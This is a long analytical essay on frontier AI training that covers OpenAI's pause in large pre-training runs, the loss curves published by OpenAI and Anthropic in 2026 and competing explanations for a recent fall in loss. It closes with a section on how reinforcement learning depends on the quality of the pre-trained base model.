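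Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would produce an equally good model, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore spend its next dollar on post-training.

This makes a smaller model attractive. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, which it already had, but Epoch AI argues that it didn't have time. This post-training takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial is slower and more expensive with a larger model because the model has to work through the practice tasks. Developers also have to design those tasks and collect the data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming, and many people had expected a model called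 GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So OpenAI took post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

This argument applies only to the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks, but even a threefold or fourfold saving would still have pushed a company short of time towards the smaller model.

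The saving was temporary, whatever its size. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months, and the next tripling would cost as much as tripling a large pre-training run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

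Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centres, suggest that OpenAI had less choice. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. ("Broadly deployed" presumably excludes GPT-4.5.) Kourabi and Patel (2026) added in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base model, and that post-training alone had driven its progress for 18 months.

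Neither article names a source for these claims, and they remain rumours, though well-informed ones. A December 2025 report is consistent with them. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google*, citing The Information, says OpenAI was working on a model called Garlic, using fixes for bugs it had found while pre-training another model, Shallotpeat.

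If OpenAI did stay on one base model for that long, that is an impressive demonstration of what post-training can do, but much weaker evidence about whether a better base model would have helped. Kourabi and Patel explicitly reject the conclusion that pre-training is dead, because Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from scaling it up over the same period.

### What would tell the explanations apart

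One account of the pause is that reasoning offered cheaper gains, and another is that OpenAI's large runs went wrong. People have also blamed a shortage of chips, the cost of serving large models, and a lack of further gains from pre-training.

A shortage of chips made larger training runs difficult. By You's estimates, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. That would have tied up around half the company's chips for three months. Inference already took 44 per cent of the compute by one estimate, and researchers needed much of the rest for experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that these experiments have to come first, because a company should know that its method is right before it pays for a huge run. The supply of chips also could not have kept up for long with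 the old convention of making each new model 100 times larger than the last. Doing so every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold every year, and even every three years requires it to grow nearly fivefold.

A shortage of chips explains why GPT-5 was not a run of 10²⁷ operations, but it doesn't explain very well why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had already found enough chips for GPT-4.5. At least one company, xAI, had chips and used them without pulling ahead. The publication Transformer describes xAI's Grok 4 as having more pre-training data than any earlier model, and estimates of its compute fall between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, but reviewers did not judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suspects that xAI tried to make up for weaker methods with brute force.

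Serving costs explain why OpenAI stopped selling GPT-4.5 better than they explain why the company didn't build on the model. A company can train a large model, distil it by training a smaller model to imitate it, and sell only the smaller one. Epoch AI therefore mentions serving costs as a possible extra motive and is unsure how much they mattered.

Exhaustion differs from the other explanations because, if pre-training had stopped improving models, more chips, better engineering and more time would not have helped. Comparing a larger and a smaller base model after the same modern post-training would distinguish it from the others. If pre-training is exhausted, the two models should end up about equally good. On any of the other explanations, the larger one should be better, and companies should return to larger runs once they can. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, expected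 such a return once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

Whether the leading laboratories all paused at once is also evidence about the cause. The new reasoning techniques soon spread to all of them and would have given each a reason to move away from larger base models, while bugs in OpenAI's runs would have slowed only OpenAI.

### Larger runs return

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a technical leader of the Gemini project, wrote on X that the model's gains came from improvements in both pre-training and post-training. He disputed the popular belief that scaling was over, saying that the step from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as any the team had seen and that there were "no walls in sight". Vinyals had an obvious interest in saying so, and he gave no figures.

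Kourabi and Patel's estimates give his view some independent support. They estimate that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably under 5 per cent of its pre-training compute at release. They think the amount rose for Gemini 3 but was still small by the standards of other laboratories. If that is right, reinforcement learning is unlikely to account for most of the improvement, and Gemini 3 is the best evidence from this period that pre-training was not exhausted. However, Google may have gained as much from better data and a better network design as from greater scale, and outsiders cannot separate these effects without a compute figure.

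Gemini 3 also suggests that part of the pause was specific to OpenAI. Google trained the model entirely on TPUs, which it designs itself, so it did not depend on Nvidia. Patel and colleagues report that a lack of power still kept Google from installing TPUs as fast as it wanted. Even so, it completed a successful large run at a time when, by their account, OpenAI had gone 18 months without one.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos followed in April 2026. Outside analysts generally assume that it is larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's biggest line, and took a correspondingly larger pre-training run. Anthropic gave neither a parameter count nor a compute figure with the announcement, so Mythos is weaker evidence of growth in training runs than its reputation suggests.

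GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, had a new base model, though there has been some confusion about this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes the Nvidia systems used to train it, but not what it started from. A few weeks earlier, in an interview that Versolexis transcribed, Brockman had described a coming model codenamed Spud as "a new base, as a new pre-train", with perhaps two years of research behind it. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies Spud as GPT-5.5.

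It is harder to say whether it was the first since GPT-4.5. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* says it was, without naming a source. But in the same interview Brockman was asked how OpenAI's models had become so much better at programming in December 2025, the month of GPT-5.2, and he said a lot of it came from "better base models". His answer contradicts Kourabi and Patel, who traced the whole GPT-5 series back to GPT-4o a few weeks after GPT-5.2 came out.

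These accounts may differ because OpenAI trained the old base model further on newer data and Brockman counted the result as a better base. Or GPT-5.2 may have used a newly pre-trained base model that the analysts missed. eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New 'Garlic' AI Model* expected Garlic to appear as either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, which would fit the second explanation. No public evidence settles the question, so the claim that OpenAI used one base model from o1 through GPT-5.2 is doubtful for GPT-5.2 itself.

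Brockman also said he had spent most of the previous 18 months on the chips and software for OpenAI's big training runs. OpenAI would not have given its president that job if it had concluded that pre-training was exhausted. It probably wanted a larger base model throughout, but for a while reasoning was a quicker way to improve its models while it dealt with technical problems and waited for chips.

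The new base model did not produce a dramatic jump at first. These are OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.5 and the model before it.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work on a computer's command line) | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software problems) | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 75.0% | 78.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 27.1% | 35.4% |

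GPT-5.5 also needed significantly fewer tokens for the same programming tasks. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison at OpenAI, but the company surely changed the post-training as well, so it does not isolate the effect of the new base model. It may also understate what the base model could do, because before the release Brockman had called GPT-5.5 an early version, with much more training to come at each stage.

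Developers paid $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, a fifteenth and a fifth of GPT-4.5's prices. OpenAI has not said how the two models compare in size, so the lower prices could reflect a smaller model, newer chips, better software or a thinner profit margin. Whatever the reason, OpenAI could now offer a new base model as its ordinary flagship, whereas GPT-4.5 had been too expensive to keep on sale.

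OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company attributes the model to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The training run was OpenAI's largest to date and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 therefore seems to have come true.

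How much of that run was pre-training is unknown. When Stratechery asked Brockman whether Astra was a new pre-train, he declined to discuss internal details but added that a lot of the compute goes into safety and alignment. The number of chips gives a rough idea of the total. If 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran at 30 per cent of that peak for three months, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 30 times the estimate for GPT-4. The real figure could easily be half or double that, because OpenAI has not disclosed how long the run lasted or what numerical precision it used.

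Training runs are growing again, but from a lower starting point than one would infer from the model numbers. Under the old naming convention, a model trained with 30 times the compute of GPT-4 would have been numbered between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. You (2025) did not expect a pre-training run of 10²⁷ operations, the scale once intended for GPT-5, before 2027.

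## What the loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic show

Until November 2026, outsiders could not check the laboratories' claims about how pre-training was going. OpenAI's engineers said that GPT-4.5's loss had fallen as predicted, and Google's Oriol Vinyals said he saw no walls ahead, but neither company gave a number. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded with its own curve twelve days later. Pachocki wrote that the chart would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but that the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He wants laboratories to agree on limits based partly on loss.

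### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured every model on the same fixed snapshot of its own code. Private code is a sensible choice because later models could have trained on almost anything public. But code is a narrow sample of text, and OpenAI admits that the snapshot is small.

The main figures appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a fuller summary on a Chinese technology site, lists the abilities that Pachocki links to them. The second column below converts each loss into a probability. A model that gave every correct token that probability would have that loss.

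| Loss | Equivalent probability | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to o1 and its successors |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Not named | Solutions to one long-open mathematical problem after another |
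| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | None yet | Unknown new abilities, which people may have no tests for |

A file of 1,000 tokens compresses to about 1,310 bits at GPT-4's loss and 1,100 bits at a loss of 0.76, or 16 per cent less. That may seem a small difference between GPT-4 and a model that solves problems mathematicians had worked on for years.

Loss is less closely tied to ability than the table suggests. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the two have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's chart. But GPT-5.2 was far better at mathematics and programming. Both models had a loss of about 0.9, so post-training made most of the difference. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss.

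He also matched the abilities to the losses after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects something important to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 because important things appeared at earlier steps, but nobody can tell from the chart what it will be.

Nobody knows the minimum loss for this text either, and the interpretation of the curve depends heavily on it. If the minimum is 0.50, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37 per cent of the reducible loss, which would take about 13 times the effective compute under the exponents of the re-fitted Hoffmann formula. If the minimum is 0.65, the same fall removes 58 per cent and would take about 125 times the effective compute. Those exponents come from much smaller models and different text, so the multiples are only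 illustrations, but they show why Pachocki warns that a small fall close to the minimum could mean a very large gain in intelligence.

### A flat stretch and a sharp fall

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, analysed the chart two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two joined straight lines, leaving out the newest model because OpenAI had not released it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

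The slow line falls by 0.022 a year, or only 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026, depending on when in 2022 one places GPT-3.5. The early step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, which accounts for roughly the whole fall. The rest of the period was close to flat, which agrees with the near-tie between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's loss fell quickly, hardly moved for almost three years, and then fell quickly again. The figure of seven times compares the last of these periods with an average of the first two. Without GPT-3.5, the ratio would be much larger. But OpenAI has improved this fast before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out less than four months apart, which makes the early rate about 0.27 a year by release date. Counting GPT-3.5 from early 2022, when OpenAI finished training it, still gives a rate of about 0.08 a year. The rate for 2026 is between these two.

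The fast line also covers only about nine months, so its yearly rate of 0.156 reflects an actual fall of about 0.12. The line is based on a handful of models, since the whole chart has only 13. There may be even fewer separate pre-training runs, because companies often build successive releases on one base model. The loss clearly fell a lot in 2026, but a few more points could easily change the exact slope and the month of the break.

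The break looks less dramatic when GPT-4.5 is included. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 14 months later. This supports the engineers who said that the GPT-4.5 run had worked. It also means that the first part of the 2026 improvement only brought OpenAI's main models down to a loss the company had already reached, though GPT-5.5 was much cheaper for customers than GPT-4.5. OpenAI first went below that loss with the GPT-6 models.

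Part of the flat stretch could be a measurement error. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new method split the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model would have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, and its average loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. GPT-4o and its successors could then have improved by 0.05 without any change on the chart. This would not explain the fall in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed its method again.

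### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

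Anthropic's loss also falls over time, and METR updated its analysis after seeing the curve. According to Techkoll's report of that analysis, Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

Anthropic's loss kept falling during the pause in large training runs, while OpenAI's stayed flat. If pre-training had reached a general limit in 2023, Anthropic's loss should have stalled too. OpenAI's flat stretch therefore reflects its own choices and difficulties more than the state of the technology.

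The values on the two charts can't be compared, however, because the companies used different text and may also split it into tokens differently. In other developers' results, loss differed far more between news articles and code than between good and bad models on the same text. Comparing slopes is also unreliable, because a fall of 0.05 means more on text where less of the loss is reducible. To find out which company is ahead, someone would have to run both companies' base models on the same private text and report the results in bits per byte.

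### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pre-training for two years, during which its researchers kept finding improvements. By this account, OpenAI put two years of research to use at once in Spud, the base model of GPT-5.5, around March 2026, close to the break in METR's plot. OpenAI also had far more chips by then than its last successful run had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession, perhaps with overlapping runs. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five or six months, long enough for a very large run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months.

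gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. The size of the fall supports gw. From the number of chips, GPT-6 Astra's training took very roughly 30 times the compute of GPT-4. That is between the 13 and 125 times that would account for a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 in the earlier illustration, so larger runs alone might explain the whole improvement since GPT-4.

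Better methods should have added to this. If they had improved threefold a year for the three and a half years between the two releases, effective compute would have grown about 1,400-fold. A fall of only 0.15 would then imply a minimum loss of about 0.70, and Pachocki expects models to go below that. This calculation is very rough, and some of Astra's compute went to reinforcement learning. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's loss in late 2026 was no lower than expected from its compute and methods. Nearly all of the improvement came in one year, though, which a backlog explains well.

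This backlog consists partly of more compute and better methods, but either could also be the main cause even if there were no backlog. In the September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes computing power as the main driver of progress and new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. If he is right, the two are hard to separate even in principle, because laboratories find better methods when they have more chips to experiment with.

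OpenAI could separate the effect of extra compute from that of better methods or data much better than outsiders can. Raschka reads the chart as proof from a closed laboratory that pre-training has not reached a plateau, but he would like to see loss plotted against training compute. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, extra compute would explain the fall in loss, whereas a position well below that curve would point to better methods or data. With only dates on the axis, readers cannot distinguish a company that trained nothing large for three years from one whose large runs had stopped helping. The chart therefore supports Raschka's view that loss can still fall, but shows little about how much compute each improvement took.

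Another possibility is that AI has begun to speed up the research itself. Pachocki writes that AI systems already contribute ideas for pre-training algorithms, and that a rapid series of fundamental advances could come as early as 2027. Davidson (2026), discussing an earlier METR study in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that additional research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress.

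A doubling would not produce a sevenfold change by itself. The timing also counts against AI assistance as the explanation, because if Spud drew on two years of research, much of that work dates from 2024 and early 2025, when coding agents were much weaker. AI assistance is more plausible for the GPT-6 models, whose developers had better tools. It may well explain part of the later fall, but the chart is not good evidence that it explains most of it.

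The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the break may come from the test. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so a code test would make them look better than they are. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on this. It measured the losses of 19 open models on three collections of text: web pages, code and a miscellaneous set. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and the losses were corrected for differences in tokens. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, so a model that was good at predicting code was usually good at predicting the rest.

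This makes Ord's explanation less likely to be the main one, but doesn't rule it out. Ivanov's models all date from January 2025 or later, so they can't show how the share of code changed after GPT-4. He also found weaker correlations between individual datasets than between his collections, and OpenAI's test uses a single codebase. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the same chart for ordinary prose.

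Each explanation leads to different expectations about what the loss will do next.

| Explanation | OpenAI's next models | Other evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up | The fall slows once OpenAI has used up the backlog | A weaker break, or none, at companies that never stalled |
| More compute | The fall follows the size of training runs, with less from each tenfold increase | Old and new models lie on one curve when plotted against compute |
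| Better methods | Loss keeps falling even at the same compute, for as long as new ideas arrive | Rivals improve as they find or copy the methods |
| AI-assisted research | The fall continues and may speed up as the models improve | Similar acceleration at every company with strong research agents |
| More code in the training data | The fall ends when the share of code stops rising | A much smaller break on ordinary prose |

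Between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average. If it returned to that pace from 0.76, it would reach 0.70 around the end of 2027. At METR's fast rate it would get there in about five months, in spring 2027, and at the slow rate in the second half of 2029. A loss of 0.70 by the middle of 2027 would therefore count against a simple catch-up, though a much larger training run could also produce it.

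Don't Worry About the Vase points out a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's unreleased model, so the loss was still falling in November. The acceleration may be continuing, or the unreleased model may be the last of several overlapping runs. The catch-up explanation fits Anthropic's curve best, because Anthropic is the company that kept improving and its curve has the weaker break. But its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, so something shared by both companies, such as larger clusters or help from AI, probably contributed.

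### Why capability indices show no matching break

Techkoll reports that METR finds no break in early 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, or METR's own equivalent, the METR Capability Index. If lower loss means a more capable model, a sudden fall in loss should appear in these indices.

The indices did speed up earlier, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on the ECI rose 90 per cent faster. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, began growing 40 per cent faster in October of that year. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. According to Techkoll, Kaplan describes the same pattern inside Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains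 on measures such as the ECI but almost no change in loss.

On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested in *Possible explanation for trend break discrepancies* that models differ in two ways that matter for benchmarks. One is the quality of the base model, which the loss measures at least in part. The other is how well a model uses additional output tokens, for example by working through a problem, checking the result and trying again. The ECI and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores on them depend on both qualities. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from better use of tokens in one period and from better base models in another, its loss could start falling faster or slower while its scores kept improving at the same rate.

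As an invented example, suppose OpenAI's models gain 16 index points in 2025, 2 from better base models and 14 from better use of tokens. In 2026 they gain another 16, but 10 come from base models and 6 from use of tokens. The contribution of pre-training would have grown fivefold, while the index would have risen by the same amount each year.

METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis is weak in that it needs the two contributions to offset each other fairly closely. They might, because a company will tend to move its effort to whichever kind of progress is cheaper at the time. The indices are also noisy, and equal steps on them may not be equal steps in ability, so a moderate break might not show up in them.

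Some evidence does support METR's view. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of four measures of progress, an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, so they have less chance to benefit from long trial and error. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks, which would also explain the result.

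Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* gives more direct support, stating that better pre-training was making OpenAI's models much smarter even when they did not reason in words. If the hypothesis is right, a test that allowed no written reasoning should show little progress at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and then clearly faster progress in 2026.

A simpler explanation for the missing break may be that the best score on an index can come from a different company each year. In the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that only OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024. Anthropic's scores had their own break in late 2025, and each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. Anthropic then caught up and began to set the best scores. If so, the industry's best ECI score in 2026 largely reflects Anthropic's progress, and a sharp fall in OpenAI's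 loss need not appear in it. It would be fairer to compare OpenAI's loss with the scores of its own models, but there are only a few of those since February 2026.

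## How reinforcement learning depends on the pre-trained model

Post-training accounts for most of what OpenAI's models gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the base model still mattered. Reinforcement learning strengthens things the model already does at least occasionally, and pre-training largely determines what those are.

### One round of training

Suppose the task is a competition maths problem whose answer is 204. The training software gives the problem to the model 16 times. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ. One may set up an equation, while another tries small cases and looks for a pattern. A checking program compares each final answer with 204 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

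In GRPO, the method that most of the studies below use, each attempt then gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update shifts the probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to that attempt's advantage, whether or not the token contributed to the result. A pointless detour in a correct solution therefore becomes more probable too. Over many attempts this should roughly even out, because detours also appear in wrong attempts. The slightly changed model then attempts new problems, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

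Now suppose the model solves this kind of problem only once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is 0.16 per cent, so about 624 groups out of 625 consist entirely of failures. In those groups every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this an optimisation dead zone, because the model learns nothing from problems just beyond its abilities. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model has to generate about 100 million tokens for each success. That success then gets an advantage of +3.87, so a single attempt, possibly a lucky guess, dominates the update for that problem.

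A developer can have the model make more attempts at each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 chip-hours to find the best number. It rose with the compute available and then levelled off. They tried up to 2,048 attempts per problem, but nothing above 512 did better. The model in the example, which succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, would have a 5 per cent chance of at least one success in 512 attempts, but this would take 32 times as much compute as 16 attempts. With a better base model, reinforcement learning would need much less compute. If more pre-training raised the success rate to 1 in 100, 15 per cent of groups would contain a success even with 16 attempts each.

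### How much a pass or fail can teach

Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), develops this weakness into a general argument about information. In pre-training, the model learns from every token. A new model could learn at most about 16 bits from each one, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. A well-trained model already predicts most of the text, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether it passed, which is at most one bit. On long software tasks, it might write a million tokens for that one bit. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning at the frontier provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

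He also cautions that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less in either stage. He adds that partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt, and that some information is worth more than the rest. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment, for example, is worth very little.

Three bits per token also overstates what pre-training provides, because it includes unpredictability that no training can remove. The re-fitted Hoffmann formula gives a compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁶ operations a loss of 2.7 bits per token, close to Ord's number, but only 0.09 bits of that is reducible. Counting only the reducible part lowers pre-training's advantage over reinforcement learning with 10,000-token attempts from about 30,000 times to about 900. One bit per attempt overstates what reinforcement learning provides as well, because luck also decides many passes and failures.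 The gap is probably still large, but its size is very uncertain.

An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast extends Ord's argument by pointing out that an attempt yields a full bit of information only when the model succeeds about half the time. If the model nearly always fails, it learns little from another failure. The table compares what the model can learn from an attempt with what it could learn from seeing the right answer, as it does in pre-training.

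| Model's success rate | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures | Most bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Over 99.9% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.0015 | 13.3 |

The essay assumes that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute. A model trained only with reinforcement learning would then spend most of its training at low success rates, where it learns almost nothing. Pre-training is efficient at those rates, so it makes sense to pre-train first and switch to reinforcement learning once the model succeeds reasonably often.

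The best reply to Ord, also from the same essay, is that the few bits from reinforcement learning are unusually valuable. They show directly whether the model finished a useful job, while most web text has little to do with that. Text also rarely shows people noticing and correcting their own mistakes, which a reasoning model has to do constantly. The limit of one bit applies to pass-or-fail checking, not to reinforcement learning in general. A reader's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, got hundreds of bits from each attempt because it learned to predict all the move probabilities of an improved version of itself.

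The argument explains well why reinforcement learning needs a good starting point, but it poorly predicts how much can be achieved from there. Ord himself has to explain why reinforcement learning has worked so well since 2024. He guesses that it produces deep but narrow skills, and that unexpected new abilities like those that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4 will become rarer.

Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning improves a model only on the kinds of tasks it was trained on. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Meta reports that Muse Spark improved smoothly on tasks outside its training set, but doesn't say how different those tasks were from the ones in it.

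### Measuring both stages together in chess

If reinforcement learning depends on the base model, a lower pre-training loss should lead to a better finished model. Testing this on large language models would mean repeating both stages many times, which costs too much. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* therefore uses chess, where small models can play reasonably well and software can check every move.

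The researchers converted human chess games from Lichess into text, using four tokens per move and a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of these games. They then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles with worked reasoning, in which the model writes out several possible continuations and picks one. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on other puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. They ran this last stage on 36 pre-trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, for 1,000 to 5,000 steps.

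The results fit a simple formula:

success rate = f(pre-training loss) + g(parameters, tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

The term f is the success rate at a fixed amount of reinforcement learning (RL) compute, and it rises as the pre-training loss falls. The term g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This gain was larger for models trained on more tokens, and depended less on model size. Better pre-training therefore gave RL a higher starting point and faster improvement.

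In these experiments, more reinforcement learning tied a model's success rate more closely to its pre-training loss instead of evening out the differences between base models. The rank correlation between lower loss and a higher success rate was 0.93 after a little reinforcement learning and 0.99 after the most. Loss even predicted the success rate after extensive reinforcement learning better than it predicted the success rate beforehand. This is important evidence that loss still measures something useful, although it comes from a small, controlled setting.

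There is less evidence that a lower pre-training loss also raises the final ceiling. Estimating a ceiling requires runs long enough for performance to level off, and only the 20-million-parameter models reached that point. Across ten of them, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12 to 47 per cent of puzzles solved, and a linear fit to pre-training loss explained 90 per cent of the variation. The researchers estimate that larger models would have needed about ten times as much compute per run to level off.

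They also used the formula to find the best split of a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million. Even with that rise, the best amount of pre-training would grow ninetyfold if the budget grew a hundredfold. Spending somewhat more or less than the best amount on either stage changes the result little.

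These shares apply to solving a puzzle on a single try. When the researchers counted puzzles a model solved at least once in 16 tries, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute.

As a check outside chess, they trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to 14 versions of it, saved at different points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of training. The versions that started with a lower loss again improved faster and finished better. This experiment used only one model size, so it can't confirm how the best share changes with scale.

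If the share kept rising by the same amount for each tenfold increase in size, it would reach about half at 680 billion parameters, but the study doesn't justify extrapolating that far. GPT-6 Astra's training took a few million times as much compute as the largest chess run, by the rough estimate from its chip count. Even within the study, predictions got worse beyond the fitted range. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points when the researchers left out one of the three smaller sizes and predicted it from the rest, but 4.8 points when they left out the largest. Chess also requires no knowledge of the world, which is much of what a language model gains from pre-training. The researchers say that their numbers are not predictions for language models. The direction of the results probably still applies, in that a better base model makes reinforcement learning more productive and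 a larger budget justifies more pre-training and more reinforcement learning.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Yue and colleagues started the dispute with *Does reinforcement learning really incentivize reasoning capacity in LLMs beyond the base model?* (2025). They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them.

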